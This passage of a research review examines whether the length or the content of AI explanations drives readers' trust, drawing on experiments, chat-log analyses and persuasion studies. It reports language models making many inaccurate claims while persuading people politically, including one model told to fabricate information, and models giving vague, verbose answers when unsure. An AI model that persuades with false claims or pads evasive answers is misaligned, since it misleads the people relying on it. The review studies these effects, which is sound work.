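- They added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error" and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| | Flagged an error | Flagged, verdict matches the reference | Flagged, verdict differs from the reference | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
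|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only about 40% of the omissions. Readers can see a contradiction in the text itself and can check an invented detail against the image. To notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and then see that it is missing.

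A detailed explanation for the cart question could be accurate without supporting its answer. It could define velocity, kinetic energy, mass and momentum, state that total momentum is conserved in a collision, and conclude that the two carts have the same velocity. Every sentence would be true, and the explanation would look thorough, but it would omit the only reason the velocities must be equal, which is that the carts stick together. The same text could precede the wrong conclusion that the carts have the same momentum, and a reader who doesn't know mechanics couldn't tell that it supports neither conclusion.

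The figure for omissions may make readers look less attentive than they were. A missing step is not obviously a "factual or logical error", and Park and colleagues note that some participants may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Their tests with an AI judge also suggest that the wording of the question matters. The judge detected 31% of the omissions when asked the same question as the participants and 79% when given definitions of the three error types, with no increase in false alarms on clean chains. People might also find more omissions if told to look for missing steps, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

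People who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for clean chains. Those who noticed one gave 3.30 and 1.99. This doesn't show that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already agree with a verdict may look less hard for faults. Results for the clean chains suggest that opinions about the verdict do affect whether people flag errors. Participants flagged 4% of these chains when the verdict matched the reference label and 27% when it didn't, although the researchers had found no error in either group.

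The reference labels reflect what most annotators thought, and moral verdicts are open to dispute, so a participant who rejected a verdict and therefore suspected the reasoning was not necessarily mistaken. Unlike with factual questions, most people also have an opinion on a moral question before they read any explanation. Participants' agreement with clean chains averaged 5.86 when the verdict matched the reference and 2.54 when it didn't. People who ask a chatbot something they don't know have no such opinion to compare with its answer, so they may miss even more omissions, but this experiment didn't test that.

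Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning chains. Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones ("definitely", "it is evident that"), while their agreement and trust hardly changed. The three versions differed by only 1.5 tokens on average, so length does not explain the effect. But these percentages appear to include chains without errors, so some of the drop could come from fewer false alarms.

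It is uncertain how often models leave out a decisive step on their own. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge the reasoning of six models and report that omissions were the most common error. But when they tested this method, the judge reported errors in 20% of the reasoning chains that people had verified as error-free. That is close to the 23% it reported for a sample of GPT-5.2's own chains, so many of the omissions it counted may not be real.

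### Checking and challenging in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to chatbots in ordinary use, rather than in an experiment, where participants know that someone is studying their judgment. They collected 489,283 pairs, each an AI answer and the user's next message, from two public datasets. ShareChat contains conversations that users of several chatbots had shared publicly, and WildChat contains conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to contribute.

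A language model classified each user reply. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or by disputing or correcting the answer ("challenging"). In the other 71.3%, they carried on without visible doubt.

Whether 28.7% is too low depends on how many of the answers were wrong, which the data do not show. The data also do not show whether users questioned the right answers or the wrong ones. Someone who verified an answer elsewhere and then carried on is counted as accepting it, and someone who gave up and left is not counted. The classification seems fairly reliable. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many such replies the classifier missed.

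Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% or more of the answers. Kim and colleagues found a similar split in who opened sources. Most of their 308 participants never did, while 45 did every time they had the chance.

The sources that helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment were rare in these conversations. Only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, while about 32% appeared to mention research, experts, reports or some other authority. The 32% figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the flagged passages a reviewer checked actually mentioned an authority. The datasets also leave out some of the sources that users could see on screen. Even allowing for both problems, answers mentioned authorities far more often than they included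 links.

After adjustment for topic, model, answer length and other differences, ShareChat users were 5.6 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer with a reasoning trace than one without, and 2.0 points more likely to check it. But WildChat users were 1.9 points less likely to challenge an answer with a trace and about equally likely to check it. In the ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT where the model was known, users questioned 37.6% of answers from reasoning models and 32.5% of those from other models.

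These figures don't show whether a visible trace makes people more or less critical. People may choose reasoning models for harder tasks, where they would have more doubts anyway, and the records don't show whether a user opened or read the trace. An experiment such as Palod and colleagues' avoids the first problem because the researchers decide who sees a trace.

Biswas and Lin included answer length only as a control and give no separate estimate of its effect. Their statistical model predicts whether a user will accept, check or challenge an answer, and they score its predictions with a version of AUC in which 0.5 again means chance. Adding length and markers for cut-off texts raised the score only from 0.615 to 0.621, so length adds little to predictions based on the topic, the chatbot and the wording of the answer. But this small gain doesn't rule out an effect on readers, since users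 often get long answers because they asked for them, and those users may differ in how much they question what they read.

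## Separating length from informational content

Asking a model for a longer explanation changes more than the number of words. Compared with the nine-word statement about the colliding carts, the detailed version makes claims about velocity, raises a further doubt and takes over 20 seconds longer to read. A longer text can also be easier or harder to follow, depending on what it adds. If readers trust the detailed version more, any of these differences could be the reason.

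Whether an answer's length or its content raises readers' confidence matters to chatbot designers. If extra words raise confidence by themselves, a developer could cut the words that add no information, and readers would lose nothing. But if readers respond to claims and reasons, shorter answers would also remove material that some readers could use to check the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues could not separate the effect of length from that of content, because each increase in length also added reasons. Other methods separate the two better, but researchers have mostly used them on texts other than AI answers to factual questions.

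### Padding a text without adding content

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to lengthen a text without adding information. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) did this with peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on papers submitted to a conference or journal. People wrote these reviews, but judging one is a little like judging an AI explanation, since in both cases the reader must decide how well the text supports its verdict.

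The team chose ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and lengthened each by hand. They turned headings into introductory sentences, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the multiple-choice ratings in words and pasted in the paper's abstract. These changes raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. Each of 458 researchers from related areas then rated either the original or the lengthened version of one review, and could consult the paper. On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the lengthened ones 4.29.

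| What the evaluators rated | Scale | Increase with padding | Chance that a padded version got the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 5 points | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 5 points | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 5 points | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Shows an understanding of the paper | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.57 |

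The last column works like AUC with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means that padding made no difference. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, 0.64 corresponds to an increase of about half a standard deviation. The effect also appeared among experienced reviewers. Meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher.

Coverage rose the most, perhaps because a review with fuller sections looks more complete. The support rating is closer to what a reader of an AI explanation has to judge. It rose less, but it still rose even though none of the added text supported anything.

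However, padding a review with the paper's abstract adds claims to the review, even if an evaluator who has the paper learns nothing from them. The experiment therefore shows that people can rate a text higher without getting new information from it, but some of them may have responded to the larger number of claims. The evaluators were also volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and they judged quality rather than the probability that a statement was true.

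Ordinary reviews couldn't have shown this, because length and content tend to increase together. *On the peer review reports* (2023) finds that papers with longer referee reports later receive more citations, and attributes this to longer reports containing more requests for improvements. That correlation is compatible with readers valuing length, content or both.

### Empty reasons

Another method is to give a reason that has the form of an explanation but no information. The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tried this in 1978 at a university photocopier. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use the machine, giving either no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The table shows how many people agreed.

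| Size of the favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages to copy | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages to copy | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The real and empty reasons are almost equally long, so comparing them shows the effect of content with length nearly fixed. Comparing the empty reason with no reason shows the effect of adding words that merely sound like a reason. An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but only the real reason helped when it was larger. Each group had just 15 to 25 people, so the percentages are rough, and letting someone use a photocopier is different from believing an answer. But the pattern fits the idea that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake.

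Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They built a prototype that recommends food and divided 30 people into three groups, which saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They conclude that empty explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. But with about ten people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 1.3 standard deviations or more, so real explanations could have produced considerably more trust without the study detecting it.

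Bad explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used an image classifier that explained its decisions. They underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to humans. The two experiments may have had different results because an explanation that plainly doesn't fit the image gives people more reason for doubt than an empty sentence does, but neither experiment tested this.

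The same comparison is harder to make with a paragraph than with a single clause. To add claims without adding words, an experimenter has to remove something else, such as examples or the phrases that connect steps. The text becomes denser and may be harder to understand. If readers' confidence then stays the same, it may be because the extra claims don't affect confidence or because readers didn't understand them.

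### Counting the claims

Researchers can also let the amount of information vary and count the claims in each conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change people's minds on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers then counted the models' checkable claims.

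The researchers call this count "information density", but it measures claims per conversation, not per word. It doubles when a conversation has twice as many words and twice as many claims, so it doesn't separate length from content.

Each model followed one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or providing facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. The strategies also differed in tone and kind of argument, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding a claim.

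The extra claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to about 10 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

Inaccuracy itself did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

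In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with human persuaders, including champion debaters, to change people's political opinions. When the researchers put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

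Measurement error probably doesn't explain that result. Word counts are exact, while automated claim counts contain mistakes, and a regression usually underestimates the effect of the variable measured with more error. The number of claims was still the stronger predictor. But participants could end the conversation after the second exchange, so people who were open to the argument may have stayed longer and received more words and more claims.

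The researchers also capped some AI messages at about the length of the debaters' messages and delayed them by about as long as the debaters took to reply. The words per conversation and words per claim in this table are estimates based on the reported averages.

| | Normal AI | Capped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Exchanges per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
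| Words per conversation | about 1,900 | about 350 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
| Words per claim | about 52 | about 29 |

The capped AI shifted opinions by 4.2 points less. The cap reduced the words, the claims and the speed together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. But the capped AI made nearly twice as many claims per word, which is evidence against the idea that the concentration of claims is what persuades.

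Content may affect people even when they don't evaluate it. Participants' impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, or that more claims give a better chance of including one that appeals to the listener. They also suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a possibility Petty and Cacioppo explored in the 1980s. If so, the number of claims would work as a cue in much the same way as the number of words.

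### When adjusting for length misleads

Researchers who can't control answer length can measure it and adjust for it statistically, as some rankings of language models do. This roughly means comparing answers as if they were all the same length. The adjustment can go wrong when length lies on the causal path from content to confidence. It normally does, because giving reasons makes an answer longer.

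Suppose that readers' confidence $C$, in percent, depends on the number of reasons $R$ and the number of words $W$ in an answer. Each reason takes 30 words, and $e$ stands for variation in length that has nothing to do with reasons:

$$C=50+2R+0.1W\qquad\qquad W=40+30R+e$$

Suppose adding a reason raises readers' confidence in an answer by 2 points because they find the reason convincing, and by another 3 because its 30 words make the answer look more thorough. The total effect is 5 points, but an analysis that adjusts for length would estimate only 2.

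Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. A developer who added a reason to an answer would see confidence rise by five points. If the developer also deleted 30 words of padding to make room for the reason, the rise would be two points. If readers found the reason unconvincing and responded only to the added length, the adjusted effect would be zero, but adding a reason would still raise confidence by three points.

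Adjusting for length can also introduce a bias. Suppose that models write more when a question is difficult and that readers are less confident about difficult questions. Among answers of equal length, those with few reasons will then tend to be answers to difficult questions, because the difficulty accounts for much of their length. Readers will have less confidence in these answers because the questions are difficult, and researchers will wrongly attribute the difference to the missing reasons. They can avoid this by using the same questions for every version.

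*Personalized to Persuade*, a study from May 2026, shows how much an adjustment can change a result. In the study, 407 people considered a fictional city's plan to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated them. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but for about half the participants it added analogies from their work or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale.

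When the assistant's tone was neutral, personalised answers averaged 118.5 words and non-personalised answers 97.5. Personalisation made the neutral assistant less persuasive (standardised effect −0.148, $p=0.033$). Controlling for answer length shrank the effect to −0.096, and it was no longer statistically significant ($p=0.314$), even though length itself did not predict persuasion.

Personalisation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in length, so there were few short personalised answers or long impersonal ones to compare. Adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of personalisation by about a third, but also made the estimate about a third less precise, and either change can make an effect lose statistical significance. The results therefore do not show that length explains the effect of personalisation, or that personalisation had no effect.

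Personalisation lengthened the answers by the same amount whether the assistant's tone was neutral or warm (with greetings, praise and emojis). It reduced persuasion by 7.6 points with the neutral assistant, while the estimate for the warm one was an increase of 4.1 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Length alone can't explain these different results, since the added length was the same.

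The neutral assistant was less persuasive when its answers included the added analogies, whereas padding had raised the ratings of peer reviews. One difference is that the padding mostly repeated relevant material, while the analogies introduced new material unrelated to the budget. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that such material may dilute the arguments, an effect psychologists have found in other settings.

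### Varying words and claims independently

A two-by-two experiment would separate length from informational content by independently varying the number of words and the number of relevant claims in each answer's explanation. For the cart question, the versions with few claims could say that the carts stick together and therefore must have the same velocity. The versions with many claims would add three more, explaining why the carts still differ in mass, momentum and kinetic energy. Each set of claims would appear in a 60-word version and a 120-word version. The experimenter could reach the word count by restating the question, announcing what comes next and repeating the conclusion.

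The experiment would need wrong answers as well, preferably ones that a model gave on its own, with claims that appear to support them. Participants would rate how likely each answer is to be correct, and each would see a given question in only one version. If $C_{120,2}$ is the average confidence in answers with 120 words and two claims, and the other symbols follow the same pattern, the average effects of words and claims are:

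$$\text{Words}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(C_{120,2}-C_{60,2})+(C_{120,5}-C_{60,5})\bigr]$$

$$\text{Claims}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(C_{60,5}-C_{60,2})+(C_{120,5}-C_{120,2})\bigr]$$

The next table gives invented results for four possibilities. Each cell shows the average confidence, in percent, first in correct answers and then in wrong ones.

| What readers respond to | 60 words, 2 claims | 120 words, 2 claims | 60 words, 5 claims | 120 words, 5 claims |
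|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words only | 65 / 55 | 73 / 63 | 65 / 55 | 73 / 63 |
| Number of claims only | 65 / 55 | 65 / 55 | 73 / 63 | 73 / 63 |
| Quality of the claims | 65 / 55 | 65 / 55 | 73 / 50 | 73 / 50 |
| Number of words and number of claims | 65 / 55 | 70 / 60 | 70 / 60 | 75 / 65 |

If only length mattered, confidence would rise when the word count doubled but not when only the number of claims increased. If only content mattered, confidence would rise with the number of claims but not with the word count. If both mattered, it would rise with each. The two could also interact. For instance, padding might raise confidence only when an explanation has few claims, so a researcher should report average confidence for all four combinations of length and content, not just the two overall effects.

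A study must include wrong answers to show whether a content effect helps readers, because average confidence in correct answers in this example is the same whether readers merely count claims or evaluate them. Counting claims raises confidence in correct and wrong answers by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 10 points. Evaluating the claims widens the gap to 23 points.

None of the studies discussed so far ran this experiment on AI answers. Goldberg and colleagues compared short and long versions of reviews with nearly the same content, but they did not include a version with more substance, and the reviews were not right or wrong the way factual answers are.

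The experiment would need more participants than Steyvers and colleagues had. If the difference they found between short and long explanations was about a quarter of a standard deviation, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 125 participants who each rate both kinds. If the number of words and the number of claims each contributed half of that difference, detecting either contribution would take about 500 participants.

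## Why readers take length as a sign of knowledge

Researchers don't know whether readers respond to the number of words or the number of claims, but psychologists have proposed several reasons why more of either makes an answer more believable. These explanations come mostly from experiments with human-written texts. Readers may use length as a shortcut when they can't or won't weigh the arguments in a text. They may infer expertise from length, since people who know a subject well can usually say more about it. Or a detailed explanation may feel complete, so readers stop looking for mistakes.

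### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished two ways people process a persuasive message. In systematic processing, they make the effort to examine its arguments. In heuristic processing, they rely on something easier to judge. Chaiken later gave the examples of a message's length, its number of arguments and the attractiveness of the person presenting it.

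Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this idea in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). They varied the number of arguments, their quality and how much the issue mattered to the reader personally. They had to vary quality because careful readers should also find nine good arguments more convincing than three. Only readers who count arguments would be as impressed by six extra bad arguments as by six extra good ones.

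Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) reported in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that people who seemed to be relying on shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where more arguments seemed to help persuade readers who had little at stake, but otherwise the effect depended on the quality of the arguments.

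According to Chaiken, people learn a rule from experience. If strong cases usually take longer to make, people come to assume that a longer case is a stronger one. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) add that people can apply such rules deliberately or without noticing, and that they trust a rule more in some situations than in others.

Wood and colleagues tested the effect of length itself by keeping the number of arguments at three. They first asked 120 psychology students to list facts they knew about environmental preservation and related things they had done. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with someone who opposed preservation. His arguments were strong or weak, and each came in a long version of about 160 words or a short one of about 70 to 80. The long versions had more detail but essentially the same information, and people in a pretest rated the long and short versions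 about equally strong. The table shows the students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers are closer to the speaker's view.

| Facts and actions listed | Strong arguments, long | Strong arguments, short | Weak arguments, long | Weak arguments, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| A moderate number | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| Many | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

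For students who could list little, the longer text raised agreement by about 1.5 points on average, and strong arguments did no better than weak ones. For those who could list a lot, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, while argument quality made a difference of 1.1. Using length as a shortcut would produce this pattern, but each cell of the table contains only 8 to 14 people, and the difference in the effect of length between the three groups was not statistically significant.

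Other results fit less well. In Chaiken's own 1980 experiment, six arguments persuaded people more than two only if they expected to discuss the topic later. The others may have gone by how likeable the writer seemed, which Chaiken also varied. The 1987 study gave some students a stake by letting them vote on their final exam questions, and found no significant overall difference between three and nine arguments. *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion* (Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues, 2005) explores a possible problem with this line of research. The "cues" in earlier experiments may have differed from the "arguments" mainly in being easier to process and in where they appeared. If so, readers who make little effort might also use a good reason, provided it is short and comes early.

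If readers of AI answers use length as a shortcut, length should matter most to those with little knowledge or little reason to care. Both descriptions fit the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. They were paid a fixed amount, and their median estimates of how well they would do on similar multiple-choice questions ranged from 30% to 45% depending on the topic, compared with 25% for guessing.

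### Detail as evidence of what the writer knows

Even readers who try hard may have to judge knowledge by indirect signs. Mercier (2026) describes judging someone's competence as an inference under uncertainty, which is particularly difficult for people who lack the knowledge themselves. Dubourg (2025) lists signs that adults use, including a confident tone of voice, quick answers, greater age and glasses. A chatbot's answer offers few of these signs, so readers may give more weight to how detailed it is.

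In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how well detail indicates a person's knowledge. They had 100 participants take quizzes on subjects such as basketball, classic rock and famous authors, and describe pictures related to each subject. Another 160 people read descriptions by two of these participants and guessed which had scored higher on the quiz.

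A separate group of raters counted the specific statements in each description. "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park" contains two, one of them false, while "long hair" doesn't count because anyone can see it in the picture. People who scored above 90% on a quiz averaged 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those who scored below 50%. Quiz scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of specific statements but only 0.10 with the number of words, and the data did not show that more knowledgeable people wrote more. The typical description had just seven words, so the study provides little evidence about paragraphs.

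Readers chose the more knowledgeable writer 65% of the time from one description and 74% from twelve. That is quite good, because knowing both writers' scores on half of the quiz would predict the higher scorer on the other half only 79% of the time.

Readers were less good at discounting false details. Bower and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the writers' actual scores and another to the readers' choices. The percentages below are converted from the models' estimates.

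| | Effect of one more true statement | Effect of one more false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the writer really was the more knowledgeable | +25% | −4% |
| Odds that a reader with a quiz score of 50% chose the writer | +38% | +15% |
| Odds that a reader with a quiz score of 90% chose the writer | +38% | about 0% |

A false detail was therefore almost no evidence of knowledge, but it still impressed readers who knew little. The model assumes that the discount for false statements grows in proportion to the reader's own score, so the last two rows are approximate. Counting specific statements worked so well because only about 14% of them were false. Bower and colleagues warn that the same habit could mislead readers of AI-generated text, which can be fluent and detailed but unsupported.

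Some numbers show how a sensible habit can go wrong. Suppose that people give a detailed answer 60% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that an answer is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{detailed})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{detailed})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{detailed}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{detailed}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

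Suppose that half of people's answers are right, and that people give detailed answers twice as often when they are right as when they are wrong. A detailed answer then has a 67% chance of being right. Now suppose that a language model is also right half the time, but gives a detailed answer 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Its detailed answers have only a 50% chance of being right. Someone who judges them as they would a person's will be 17 percentage points too confident, however carefully they read. This example does not show whether real models behave this way.

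Steyvers and colleagues cite Bower and colleagues as evidence that people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations. Bower and colleagues' main finding concerns specific statements, so it supports a preference for detail better than a preference for length. Inferring knowledge from specific detail also can't explain why padding raised the ratings of peer reviews, or why Wood and colleagues' least knowledgeable students agreed more with longer versions of the same arguments. Readers would have to be treating wordiness itself as a sign of knowledge, and it was hardly a valid sign even for the people in Bower and colleagues' study.

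### Explanations that feel complete

Detail might also make readers less likely to notice what is wrong with an explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant facts about the brain. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying when they included the brain facts. According to a summary reprinted in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, the effect was especially striking for bad explanations, where the brain facts masked faults that would otherwise have stood out.

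The explanations with brain facts were always longer, so their length could have made them more appealing. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from brain facts by writing a long and a short version of each type of explanation. They lengthened explanations with superfluous wording. The bad explanations restated the finding without giving a cause. More than 300 students and online workers rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3.

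| What the researchers compared | Higher average rating | Lower average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad explanations | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Long and short explanations | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| With and without brain facts | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Length and brain facts each independently raised satisfaction with an explanation. The effect of length was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation and less than a third of the effect of quality. It appeared only among women, who rated long explanations at 0.38 and short ones at −0.03. Men rated long ones at 0.27 and short ones at 0.33. The researchers could not account for this difference between women and men, and it could be a coincidence.

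The superfluous wording apparently made both good and bad explanations more appealing. If length hid faults, it should have helped bad explanations more, but the model that best fitted the data included no such difference. These ratings therefore don't show that people stopped looking for errors. Brain facts may do more harm than extra words. In a second experiment, people comparing two explanations usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

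If detail stops readers from looking for errors, longer explanations of AI answers should reduce checking and make wrong answers harder to reject. Kim and colleagues found that people asked far fewer follow-up questions about wrong answers that came with an explanation, which is consistent with less checking. But the explanation may already have answered some of their questions, and the researchers compared answers with and without explanations, not long explanations with short ones.

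Steyvers and colleagues found moderate evidence that participants were no better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they read long explanations than when they read bare statements. This is only weak evidence against a large masking effect, because a bare statement contains no reasoning whose faults extra text could hide, and most participants knew too little to find faults in the longer versions.

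### Where the explanations make different predictions

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations "at a shallow level", relying on simple cues such as length. They base this on the finding that longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That finding fits their conclusion, but it would also occur if participants read every word carefully, couldn't check the physics and reasonably assumed that a detailed answer came from a knowledgeable source, or if a long explanation felt more finished to them.

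Length may persuade people by making the writer seem knowledgeable, or it may act as a shortcut that involves no judgment of the writer. If it makes the writer seem knowledgeable, the people it persuades should rate the writer as more expert. Students in Wood and colleagues' study did rate the speaker as more expert overall when his arguments were long. But length clearly changed opinions only among the least knowledgeable students, whose average expertise ratings were almost identical, at 9.5 out of 15 for long arguments and 9.6 for short ones. The most knowledgeable students gave average ratings of 10.4 and 8.2, although length hardly affected their opinions. These results favour the shortcut explanation, but the groups were small and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

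Experiments on AI answers could separate the explanations more directly by changing what readers have at stake or what they know about the model. The table shows how each change should affect the extra confidence that readers have in longer answers.

| Change for the reader | If length is a shortcut | If length is evidence about the writer | If length makes an answer feel complete |
|---|---|---|---|
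| A right judgment earns more money | Shrinks for readers able to weigh the reasons | Changes little | Shrinks if readers keep checking for longer |
| Feedback shows that long answers are right no more often | Shrinks if readers know they use the rule | Shrinks | Changes little |
| Readers learn that detail costs the model nothing and appears whether or not it is right | Shrinks if readers know they use the rule | Shrinks or disappears | Changes little |

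Raising the stakes should be the best way to tell whether readers use length as a shortcut or infer knowledge from it, because a motivated reader has no reason to ignore evidence that seems valid. There are hints from two experiments that stakes matter, though neither varied length. In the photocopier experiment, an empty reason worked only for a small favour, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice about mazes when a correct answer earned more. Palod and colleagues offered every participant payment for correct verdicts on AI answers, so their results can't show what effect the payment had.

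Feedback is rarer in these studies. Kim and colleagues' participants never learned whether the AI had been right, which makes it hard to discover that a cue is useless. Steyvers and colleagues did not vary payment, feedback or what participants knew about how the model wrote. Their participants knew that a language model had produced the explanations and still had more confidence in the longer ones. But they may not have understood that the model could have written an equally detailed case for another answer.

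An experimenter could teach readers this by showing them detailed explanations of both a right and a wrong answer to the same practice question. Some readers would see this demonstration before rating long and short answers, and others would not. The experimenter would then check whether the demonstration narrowed the gap in confidence between long and short answers, since lower confidence overall might only mean that people had become more sceptical of everything the model writes. If length normally raises confidence by a quarter of a standard deviation, as estimated earlier, the study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the demonstration removed the effect, and about 1,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting that it halved the effect.

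## Whether longer model answers are more often correct

Trusting longer answers more is a mistake only if they are not correct more often, or if the difference is smaller than readers assume. Cue validity is the relation between a cue and the truth, here how much more often long answers are correct than short ones. Cue use is the relation between a cue and people's judgments, here how much more confident readers are in long answers than in short ones.

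Suppose a model gives 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and 140 of the 200 are right. A reader has 80% confidence in every long answer and 60% in every short one, so cue use is 20 percentage points. The table shows what happens when the 60 wrong answers are split differently between long and short ones.

| Cue validity | Long answers right | Short answers right | Wrong answers given 80% confidence | Reader's AUC |
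|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 points | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 60 | 0.62 |
| 0 points | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 60 | 0.50 |
| −20 points | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 60 | 0.38 |

The reader's confidence matches the accuracy at each length only in the top row. The averages don't show the mismatch in the other rows, because mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 70% in every row. When validity is negative, the reader gives the higher rating to two thirds of the errors and would do better to trust the short answers more.

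Steyvers and colleagues presented each answer at every length, so length did not indicate whether an answer was correct in their experiment. Their results show that readers use length as a cue. Whether it misleads them in ordinary use depends on how length varies with a model's accuracy when nobody controls it. That relation may differ between answers, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations.

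### Final answers

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 410 and 500 questions from each of five datasets. Four of the datasets require finding a fact in a long text, such as a research paper or a book, and the fifth covers general knowledge and reasoning. Every correct answer had one to three tokens, and the models had instructions to be as concise as possible, so the researchers counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. For example, when asked how large a dataset was, one model responded "It is very large", but the correct answer was 3029.

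The researchers call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They scored each response by recall, the share of the correct answer's tokens that it contained. Recall favours verbose responses, which have more chances to include the right words, but concise responses still scored 12 points higher on average. The average gap ranged from about 9 points on a mixed set of long-text questions to 20 on questions about research papers. The largest single gap was 28 points, for Llama 3 70B on the research-paper questions. Verbose responses did better in only 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Stronger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and GPT-4o's average of 15.5 points was larger than most.

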